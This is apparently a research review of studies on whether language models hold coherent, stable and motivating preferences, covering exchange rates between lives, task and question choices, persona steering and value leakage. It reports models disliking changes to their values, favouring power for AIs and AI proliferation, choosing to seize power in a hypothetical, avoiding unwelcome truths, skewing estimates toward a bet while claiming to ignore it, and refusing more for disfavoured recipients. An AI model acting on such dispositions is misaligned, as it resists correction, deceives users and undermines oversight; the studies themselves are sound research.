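That figure describes preferences averaged over both orders. When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how a model expresses indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Treating "always A" as a 50–50 split made a model's other choices easier to predict across a wide range of models, as it should if they are right.

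The researchers also translated the questions given to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long stretches of software engineering text. The scores from the different versions correlated strongly. Other researchers dispute how stable such preferences are, and the next section covers their evidence.

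The researchers also had models read one outcome at a time and trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the outcome's score from the network's internal activity. In the larger models, the probes' scores predicted choices almost as well as scores fitted directly to the answers. So the network's activity already contains information about how much the model will favour an outcome before it sees the alternative. But a probe can't show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

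None of these results rules out imitation. People's preferences are fairly coherent, so a model that accurately imitated one consistent person would also make predictable choices with few cycles.

### Gambles, means and free choices

Gambles provide a way to check whether the distances between a model's fitted scores reflect anything beyond how consistently it chooses. An agent satisfies the expected utility property if the value it places on a gamble equals the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

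U(gamble) = p₁ × U(result 1) + p₂ × U(result 2) + …

Suppose a model's choices give $0 a score of 0 and $100 a score of 1. A coin toss between the two should then score 0.5. The researchers included gambles like this in the same forced choices as everything else, so each gamble received its own score. If the coin toss scored 0.8, the error would be 0.3. The average error fell as models became more capable.

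In a second version, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" covers several possible winners, so its score should be the average of the scores for each candidate winning, weighted by that candidate's chances. The error again shrank as models became more capable, and its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was −0.68. More capable models therefore seem to combine their preferences with their probability estimates, although they may do this better partly because their estimates are more accurate.

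Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to an end. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, the first starting state leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' scores came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, which shows that the formula doesn't fit just any set of scores.

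The last structural test did not limit the model to two options. One question was which single painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The researchers compared its answer with the scores it had given the candidates in forced choices. The largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so 36.6% of the time. With, say, ten candidates, a random answer would match 10% of the time, so the scores do carry over to another format. But the test still covers only what models say, and even the largest models often named something other than their top-scoring option.

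### What large models have in common

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by treating each model's scores as a list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. They found that this similarity rises with scale, including between models from different families. They suspect that the models converge because developers train them on overlapping text. If so, agreement among ten large models is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views separately.

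Political preferences show the same clustering. The researchers compared each model's preferences over 150 proposals for American policy with those of more than 30 political figures and party averages. Most models clustered on the left. However, the researchers got the politicians' preferences by telling Llama 3.3 70B to answer as each politician. The simulated Bernie Sanders correlated 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump, so the simulation at least separates the parties. It can't show how far the models' preferences are from those of real politicians, let alone voters.

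Only the experiment on waiting for money has a known human pattern to compare with, and it comes from earlier research on people rather than from new participants. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. From the answers, the researchers estimated how large the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent. They then compared two curves for the present value of a dollar that arrives in n months:

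exponential: value = dⁿ

hyperbolic: value = 1 / (1 + kn)

If k = 0.1, a dollar in a year's time is worth 45 cents now, and d can be set to give the same figure. A dollar in five years' time is then worth 14 cents on the hyperbolic curve but only 2 cents on the exponential one. An agent with the hyperbolic curve would wait five years for $7,000 instead of taking $1,000 today, while one with the exponential curve would want more than $51,000 to wait that long. People tend to discount hyperbolically, and so did GPT-4o. The hyperbolic curve also fitted better as models grew, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. In this case, greater capability brought models closer to a human pattern, even though economists often count that pattern as a bias.

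The researchers also labelled outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and checked whether models preferred the ones that gave more. Most models, whatever their size, moderately favoured non-coercive power. More capable models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. Many models also moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to have their values changed. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The stronger the current preference, the more the larger models tended to dislike the reversal. The researchers do not think this shows that current models resist retraining, but it was one reason they then tried to rewrite a model's utilities, which this report covers later with other methods of steering.

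### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are about how many of one thing a model would trade for another. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers obtained scores for several quantities N and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the score of a single unit, since ln 1 = 0, and a is how strongly the score responds to quantity. Going from 1 life to 10 raises the score as much as going from 10 to 100. The curve often fitted closely, and the researchers dropped goods that it did not fit closely.

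An exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two goods have equal scores. If countries A and B have the same slope a, then

lives in A per life in B = e^((b_B − b_A) / a)

If the slope is 1 and b is 2.3 higher for country B than for country A, the model is indifferent between ten lives in A and one in B, because e^2.3 is about 10. GPT-4o's preferences implied that roughly ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In another comparison, it valued ten Christian lives the same as the life of one atheist. Mazeika and colleagues describe these rates as implicit in GPT-4o's choices, because the model may deny valuing one nationality over another when asked directly.

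The rate of ten depends on the slope as well as on the preference for one nationality, because the formula divides by the slope. With the same gap of 2.3 in b, a slope of 2 gives a rate of about 3, and a slope of 0.5 gives a rate of about 100. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore produce extreme rates from a modest preference between countries. Someone who wants to correct the rate needs to know whether the model's sensitivity to nationality or to the number of lives is unusual.

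When the slopes differ, there is no single rate. In this invented example, country A has a = 1 and b = 0, while country B has a = 0.5 and b = 2.3.

| Lives in B | Lives in A with the same score | Lives in A per life in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The model seems to favour B when one life is at stake, neither A nor B when a hundred are, and A when ten thousand are, so a headline that gave only the rate for one life would be accurate but quite misleading.

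The researchers used the same method to compare the wellbeing of individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Most people would reject these rankings if someone stated them as principles. But the researchers did not give any people the same forced choices, and people might also value lives unequally. The results therefore show that GPT-4o departs from the ideal that every human life counts the same, but not how far it departs from what people would actually choose.

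### Making models do what they choose

Wang and colleagues tested twenty models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made each model carry out the tasks it chose.

In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and alphabetizing words. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. Each model made 900 choices, which for most tasks ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 versus 160.

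A model that usually chooses the shorter list may dislike tedium or may just prefer to write less. To distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of output. For each type of task, they fitted a curve to the probability that a model chose the shorter version at each length, then averaged the curve over a range of lengths. The tedium gap is the average for tedious tasks minus the average for creative ones, so averages of 0.80 and 0.55 would give a gap of 0.25. Most models had a positive gap, meaning they chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious.

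The gap also tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though with so few models the second figure could plausibly be chance. In both groups, the more capable models chose the shorter version of tedious tasks more often. The more capable reasoning models also chose longer creative tasks. A wish to save effort would explain the choice of shorter tedious tasks, but not the choice of longer creative ones.

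### Questions models would rather answer

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues selected 20 real questions from the website Quora for each of nine types, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. They added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write about anything they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that might have prompted each text. An essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a casual question about why scientists were only now discovering so much about them. Each model then received 900 pairs of questions, chose one from each pair and answered it.

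Leisure questions scored highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while ethical judgements and requests for recommendations scored low for all twenty models. The rankings were largely similar across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs.

The leisure result may be confounded, because a language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote the others. The models tested may have been responding partly to model-written text. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing that model real Quora questions and varying the length, grammar and capitalisation of its questions. They still accept that a preference could be caused by a trait that is only correlated with a category.

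To look at such traits directly, they had each model label 514 questions for 15 features, then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The table shows some of the combined results for the twenty models, converted into probabilities. The comparison is with an otherwise identical question that has the lowest level of the trait.

| Trait of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance that a model picks it |
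|---|---|---|
| An answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

Models also preferred well-written questions and ones in a distressed tone. Developers try to train the preference for helpful answers and the aversion to harmful ones, but they don't try to train the aversion to unwelcome truths, which was more than twice as strong as the aversion to harm. Wang and colleagues call this aversion covert sycophancy. Older models flattered their users openly, and the researchers suggest that training against flattery may have left models with a subtler way to avoid displeasing people, by choosing another question.

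The labels are somewhat uncertain, since models often disagreed about which questions had an unwelcome answer. The aversion was stronger with each model's own labels than with the majority's, as one would expect if a model reacts to its own reading of a question. But the experiment measured only which question a model chose to answer, not whether it would lie or soften the truth if it had to answer the other one. An ordinary chatbot user asks one question at a time, so this aversion would matter most for an agent that can choose which of several requests to handle first.

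### Jobs and free time

For the third experiment, Wang and colleagues took 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Each model was given 720 pairs of tasks from different sectors and chose one task from each pair. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, and retail and finance also ranked low. Models agreed less about jobs than about questions, with a median correlation of 0.53 between their rankings of sectors, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed. Models of similar strength tended to have similar preferences.

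When free to write anything, the twenty models produced very similar essays. Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled the essays, classed 336 of the 400 as contemplative. Memory was the most common topic, followed by attention, and the models rarely wrote the informative or instructional prose that makes up most of what they normally write.

Their behaviour diverged when they had a terminal, web access and a prompt saying they had free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used more tools and covered more topics within a session, whereas some weak ones got confused and quit early. Skill probably explains part of this trend, because a model that can't use a terminal has fewer options.

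Mazeika and colleagues found that models converge in their answers to hypothetical questions, but this convergence appears only partly in what they do. Models tend to agree about which questions to answer and what to write about, and agree much less about which jobs to do or how to use a computer.

### Do preferences become more coherent with capability?

Both groups say that models already have preferences of their own. On the Quora questions, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have a smaller share of triples that formed cycles (a correlation of −0.67). More capable models also tended to have stronger preferences, meaning that their fitted choice probabilities were further from 50%. The correlation was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for jobs. These trends kept the same direction when the researchers replaced their capability index with any of six alternatives.

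Position bias can inflate the cycle count, so the researchers repeated the analysis without any model whose bias reached 200 Elo points, enough to make it choose one position about 76% of the time when the options are equally attractive. For questions, 14 models remained and the correlation weakened slightly, to −0.60. The correlation based only on the models' rank order fell to −0.43, which could be due to chance. For jobs, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25, far from statistically significant.

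Wang and colleagues still prefer the full results, which is reasonable for predicting how an agent will behave. But position bias makes it harder to tell whether a model's preferences among tasks become better organised, and removing it leaves decent evidence for questions and very little for jobs. Excluding models also leaves fewer to compare, so the weak result for jobs doesn't rule out a trend. Position bias affects the findings on strength less, because they come from scores that already correct for it.

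### Preferences nobody seems to have trained

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Developers want models to do tedious work because customers will pay for it, and they often reward it in training. Many of the tested models were trained heavily on coding, yet they would rather discuss an abstract topic than help someone fix a computer. A model trained to be honest and helpful should have no reason to avoid unwelcome truths, and no obvious part of training would make a model dislike real estate.

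They conclude that such preferences are neither aligned nor misaligned. A taste for abstract questions doesn't directly advance anyone's goals, but it is compatible with human flourishing. They compare it to people's private preferences. One accountant may enjoy audits, for example, while another prefers tax returns.

The case for calling these preferences "emergent" is that they have no obvious explanation, which is weaker than evidence that training did not produce them. The researchers could not test the base models, so they can't tell whether a preference came from pretraining or post-training. A dislike of tedious work, for example, could come from the many complaints about it in the pretraining text. The description "neither aligned nor misaligned" fits a liking for essays about memory well enough, but it fits a disposition to avoid unwelcome truths less well, because users have a clear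 interest in hearing those truths and the model is supposed to help them.

*AI Revealed Preferences* also has no human baseline, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't measure how far models differ from people. Several of the preferences it found look human. Many people would rather write jokes than alphabetise 160 words, and many would avoid telling a stranger something hurtful. A model's aversion of −310 Elo points could be stronger than people's, weaker or about the same. To find out, researchers would have to offer people the same pairs of questions and have them answer the ones they chose.

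### Favourite people, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses forced choices between real people or institutions to test models' preferences. It displays results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models are asked which of two people they would rather work for, trust more to do the right thing, care about more, or would prefer to see gain influence. They are also asked similar questions about companies and countries.

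Each model compares every possible pair once in each order, with its reasoning mode switched off. It gives a brief reason and then a choice, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the choices into Elo scores. Phan and colleagues report clear differences in whom the models favour, trust and want to see succeed. These are stated preferences, since choosing an employer on the dashboard doesn't lead to a job there. The method also discards refusals, so if a model mostly declines to compare controversial figures, its ranking will depend on the comparisons it found easier. The published method includes no human respondents, so a model's low opinion of a company might match the public's.

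The nonprofit CivAI runs a separate demonstration in which visitors can compare their own answers with those of 20 models, though this compares the models with only one person at a time. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a test, run ten times, in which models picked their favourite person from four technology executives and Mahatma Gandhi. Nearly every model picked Gandhi, but Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 always picked Elon Musk, who runs the company that made them. Grok 4.1 Fast gave that connection as a reason. The older Grok-3 preferred Gandhi, so models from the same developer can differ sharply even on a question where most models agree.

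Another of CivAI's questions described a corrupt government that had survived decades of peaceful protest. Most models chose to overthrow it and take power themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing, but explained that it was objecting to the options, not recommending inaction. A score fitted only to the choices would show a preference for doing nothing.

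## The view that models have no stable preferences

Someone who denies that language models have preferences may be denying coherence, stability or motivation. Coherence means that a model's choices within one test fit on a single scale. Stability means that the ranking stays the same when the wording, the answer format or the model's assigned role changes. Motivation means that the ranking affects what the model does when it isn't being asked to rank anything. A model could have one without the others. For example, it might rank 500 outcomes without any cycles, but rank them quite differently when told to answer as a career coach, and work equally hard whichever outcome was at stake.

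Critics mostly accept that models' preferences are coherent, but dispute whether they are stable and whether they motivate behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the coherence finding in seven models before challenging the claim about motivation. Their fitted scores predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices.

### Changing the format of the question

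Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the cultural values of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or by having the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 across 15 countries, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A researcher might therefore match a model to a different country just by reversing the list of options.

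In a less direct test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models judged 600 pairs of letters. Their ratings shifted on at least three of the six values when the researchers asked for separate ratings instead of a comparison, asked for reasons first, changed the number of points on the scale, or told the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Some of these changes could reasonably affect a rating. Giving reasons first lets the model think, and an applicant may judge a letter differently from the person hiring. Shifts caused by reversing the options are clearer evidence of instability, because the order shouldn't matter.

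Defenders reply that careful researchers average over such variations, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the order of options. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had five language models reword each prompt and measured how much the results varied. A model's scores on a values questionnaire typically varied by about 9% of their average, but its choices between concrete actions varied by only 2.5%. Asking for decisions instead of self-descriptions therefore removes much of the problem. Averaging works well when different wordings scatter the answers around a common centre. When the wordings push the answers in opposite directions, averaging can make firm but conflicting answers look like indifference, as it does with position bias.

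People's answers also depend on the format, and Khan and colleagues chose their variations of the cover-letter test partly because survey researchers use similar ones on people. But they did not give any people both formats, and the difference between countries doesn't measure how much one person's answers change. Huang and colleagues repeated five scenarios for each of their 47 human participants, with the four options in a new order, and people chose the same action only 69% of the time. Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with having preferences, and critics would need to show that the same changes affect models' answers more than people's.

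Khan and colleagues also tested extrapolation, meaning whether a model's agreement with a culture on a few values predicts its agreement on others. The models answered a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by the six values the survey measures. Groups based on only a few of those values matched the original ones little better than chance. The same happened with real people's answers, so the result is more a reason for caution about short surveys than about models.

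To test steerability, the researchers asked models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from real people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. A prompt optimised on examples of real answers reduced this to 1.9 times. The models were bad at imitating these people, but that does not show that they lack preferences of their own, because a model with strong preferences would also be hard to steer towards someone else's.

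### Allowing the answer "no preference"

Khan and colleagues then repeated the comparison of lives in different countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used to calculate GPT-4o's exchange rates, with the same 11 countries and each pair presented in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as it had in the original study, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair.

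They conclude that such preferences are largely constructed by how researchers ask. That seems too strong, because if GPT-4o had been strictly indifferent, its forced answers should have cancelled out across the two directions, and they didn't. It apparently treats lives as equal when the format allows a neutral answer and leans towards some countries when it doesn't. Post-training would also encourage the neutral answer, so that answer isn't necessarily a better guide to what the model would do. Unlike a chatbot, an agent that has to send the only ambulance to one of two callers can't decline to choose between them.

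### Changing the situation

*Alignment Revisited* uses 23 questions about general principles, such as whether pay should depend on how much an employee contributes. Each question has ten paraphrases and is followed by concrete scenarios that change one detail at a time. The deviation is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it follows that principle in the scenarios. For example, a model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 53% of the time would have a deviation of 0.37. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers could not calculate one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it was neutral on most of the general questions.

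Some of the reversals look like real inconsistency. GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on contribution. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others wanted equal bonuses, it said he was trying to maximise his pay. But when the prompt put GPT-4.1 in the colleague's position, it explained the same demand by saying that performance is hard to measure.

Other reversals are easier to defend. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would steer a self-driving car into one pedestrian to spare five, but not into two to spare five. The researchers count the second decision as a deviation, but someone who accepts one death to save five people need not accept two. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and the answer is a prediction about people, not a preference. Stable preferences require the same choice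 only when nothing relevant to the chooser has changed, and it is often debatable whether a detail is relevant.

The same doubt applies to research by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) for the Federal Reserve. Most of the models they studied preferred equal splits in simple games about dividing money, and were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. Hiding the social context, among other changes, weakened this preference. But if nothing in the prompt suggests that another person is involved, a model that takes more money has not necessarily lost its preference for fairness.

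### Changing the role

Telling a model to play a different character can change its preferences much more. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted scores to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made among thousands of tasks. They also had Gemma play various personas, including a mathematician, a strategist obsessed with influence and an evil character. The evil persona's scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, so the assistant's ranking barely predicts the evil character's. By contrast, adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" left the ranking nearly unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98.

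A critic could conclude that the preferences belong to the character and not to the model. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the characters have anything in common. They trained a linear probe to predict the default assistant's scores from the network's internal activity, then applied it to the same network's activity when it played other characters. If the probe had detected only what the assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should have correlated at about −0.15 with that persona's actual scores, but they correlated at +0.24. Part of the network's activity therefore seems to represent how attractive a task is to whichever character the model is playing.

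The researchers also used the probe to change choices. Its weights define a direction in the network's internal activity. They pushed the activity in that direction on the words describing one task and in the opposite direction on the words describing the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to 99% with the strongest push for it. Pushing equally hard in a random direction had no effect. The assistant's direction also changed the other personas' choices, and could even make the evil persona choose benign tasks.

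These results do not carry over fully to the larger model. The same kind of steering failed on Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's default assistant could not predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. The study supports the view that preferences are stable within a character. Post-training gives chatbots a default character, which helps keep their preferences steady in ordinary use, but anyone who can change the character can change the preferences.

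The change is not always complete. Huang and colleagues told four models either to select the action that best expressed a particular value or to answer as a person who strongly held that value. The models selected the right action 89% of the time on average when given the first instruction, and did slightly worse when playing the person. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the value of achievement. Huang and colleagues call this resistance to role-play, but the drop was small enough that the models could still usually act on an assigned value.

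### Offering models what they prefer

Even a stable ranking might have no effect on a model's behaviour outside the test that produced it. Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' favourite outcomes as rewards. For example, a model that cares about giant pandas might write a better essay if winning a competition would save some.

The researchers tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first compared four kinds of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different political policies. The researchers then paired an outcome from the top third of each model's ranking with one of the same kind from the bottom third.

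For each pair of outcomes, the model entered two writing competitions with identical instructions except for the outcome. The researchers told the model that the judges would see only the text and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund the outcome, such as a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. The tasks were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without knowing which outcome each text was written for, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

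More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Among the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). This near-even split would mean little if the models always did their best or the judges could not tell good work from mediocre work, so Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
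|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none. After the plea, models wrote longer essays with rarer words and deeper arguments. A preferred outcome hardly changed these features.

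Zhou and Ackerman checked several ways they might have missed an effect. Larger gaps between the scores of the two outcomes did not reliably produce one. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task, the only one where they tried it. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. A small effect is still possible, since the confidence interval allows preferred outcomes an advantage of up to 3.6 percentage points over an even split, compared with the 26.8-point advantage from the plea for effort.

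One reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the study, objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes, such as funding bioweapons that target ethnic groups, appeared in the same competition and did affect the models' work. When models reasoned in writing, they also showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. Another reader asked how people would behave. The study had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people who want to save pandas would write better essays under the same conditions.

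The harmful outcomes show that an outcome can affect how well a model works, which supports the method but is also a problem for the conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that models had probably been trained to reject, so the drop in quality could be a partial refusal resulting from that training. But the models presumably disliked these outcomes too, and Ackerman noticed what looked like a similar drop for some of the policies that models ranked lowest. Models may do worse work for outcomes they strongly reject but not try harder for ones they favour.

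Defenders can also reply that a preference is not the same as an incentive. A professional translator may care which charity receives the fee and still translate equally well for either. In the competitions, the models never chose between the two outcomes, so their work could not show which they would have picked. The result also doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, whose models chose between tasks and then did them. But it does undermine the common inference that a model that ranks the lives of some nationality low will work less hard when those lives are at stake.

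### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* Five unnamed frontier models compared 72 possible recipients of donations. When a simulated user then asked which of two recipients to support, the ranking implied by each model's advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with its own preferences. However, asking for this advice is close to asking for the preference again. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own tastes.

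Refusals are more informative because the researchers did not ask for them. Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to repeat a request for donation advice before a model answered. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The effects on accuracy were tiny. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, with correct answers earning money for a recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the strongest case, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, but they tested only ten recipients on those tasks and could have missed a small effect.

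Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences once they have a task to do, or the preferences may be shallow associations with little influence on behaviour. Suppressed preferences could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker training. Shallow associations may never matter much, though the researchers do not rule out that their effects grow with scale.

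Huang and colleagues compared models with people on a related gap, between the values they report and the values their choices express. Ten models and 47 people in the United States rated how much they resembled the people described in a 40-item questionnaire, which measures ten values such as security and achievement. They then chose actions in dilemmas based on Reddit posts, where each of the four options expressed a different value. The correlation between ratings and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so the difference between the two means little. Anyone who concludes from this gap that models have no preferences would have to conclude the same about people.

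The choices of any two models also had a correlation of at least 0.99, while for pairs of people the correlation ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Random answering can't produce such agreement. But the agreement may reflect which options were sensible advice more than what the models value. A model could avoid an option that expresses power simply because it would be a bad way to treat a flatmate.

Preferences can also shift between kinds of decision. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when making one-off choices than when playing strategic games. Developers who want to predict how an agent will negotiate should therefore test it in negotiations rather than rely on its one-off choices.

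### When the answer itself decides the outcome

Some experiments do find that preferences affect a model's work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the reverse. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold benefited the good cause. In one case, where the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its estimate until it reached 36 million, while stating that it was ignoring the bet.

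In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send Bitcoin using a tool that always failed. Models tended to make more attempts for recipients they had said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fewer than twenty recipients, the lowest figure could easily be due to chance.

These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. The giraffe question leaves room for judgement, and a model can secure the donation just by moving its estimate across the threshold, whereas a model writing an essay has no such simple way to win. Slama and colleagues also found stronger effects on advice and refusals, where models have discretion, than on questions with one right answer. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, so differences between the models may matter too.

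### A test that would decide between the views

All these studies of motivation compare outcomes that a model already ranks differently. A better test would be to change how much the model values an outcome and see whether its work changes. Slama and colleagues suggest using steering to establish cause and effect, and the method of Gilg and colleagues could provide that steering, at least for Gemma.

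The researchers would begin with outcomes that Gemma ranks consistently across several wordings, even when it is allowed to answer "no preference". They would then enter Gemma in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition and steer its internal activity on the words that describe the outcome, upwards in one run and downwards in another. They would again include a plea for effort to confirm that the judges can detect better work.

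Steering could also affect the writing directly. Gilg and colleagues found that pushing Gemma's activity in the same direction throughout a prompt made it comply with many harmful requests it normally refused. The test therefore needs a second version of the competition, in which the sponsor funds the outcome no matter who wins. Any improvement in that version would be a side effect of steering, because better work would not make the outcome more likely.

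If preferences motivate Gemma, steering it to value an outcome more should improve its essays more when the outcome depends on winning than when it doesn't. If the rankings only describe how Gemma answers questions about outcomes, steering should change which outcome it picks without this extra improvement in its essays. Researchers could run the same comparison with the giraffe question, using a bet that depends on the estimate and a donation that happens regardless. If the effect appeared in the estimates but not in the essays, that would mean preferences influence Gemma mainly when its own judgement can bring about the outcome.

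## Traits that AI evaluators weigh more or less than people do

Steering Gemma could show whether a preference affects its work, but researchers need a comparison with people to learn whether people share it. They have people and models judge the same items, then estimate how much each trait of an item affects each group's judgments.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of the preferences of people and 32 language models, using real conversations between users and chatbots. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own stance, and clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models, put more emphasis on correctness, clarity and harmlessness. Giving a model more of the traits that a judge liked best or least moved its score by up to 32 points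 out of 100 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark graded by a language model.

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that models prioritise some traits differently from people and match human preferences better when judging text than when writing it. The weights an LLM judge gives to traits may therefore understate how far the same model's writing departs from what people want.

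### Overlooked merits and surface cues

When a model gives a trait more weight than people do, the trait may be an overlooked merit, meaning that it makes an item better for its purpose but people fail to notice it. The trait may also be a surface cue, such as formal vocabulary, that often accompanies quality without adding to it. A model that relies on a surface cue will keep rewarding it even when the quality is absent.

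One way to tell them apart is to change only the suspected cue and see whether the model's verdict changes. Another is to point the trait out to people and ask them again. Some items also have an outcome that neither people nor models decide, such as whether a program runs or a borrower repays a loan.

Of the traits in Li and colleagues' results, correctness is the one people are most likely to have overlooked. Most users want true answers, but an error in a fluent paragraph is easy to miss. If people who preferred a faulty answer changed their minds after being shown the mistake, that would suggest GPT-4-Turbo was giving weight to something they had missed. People who mark an answer down for admitting limits, however, have probably noticed the admission and wanted a fuller answer.

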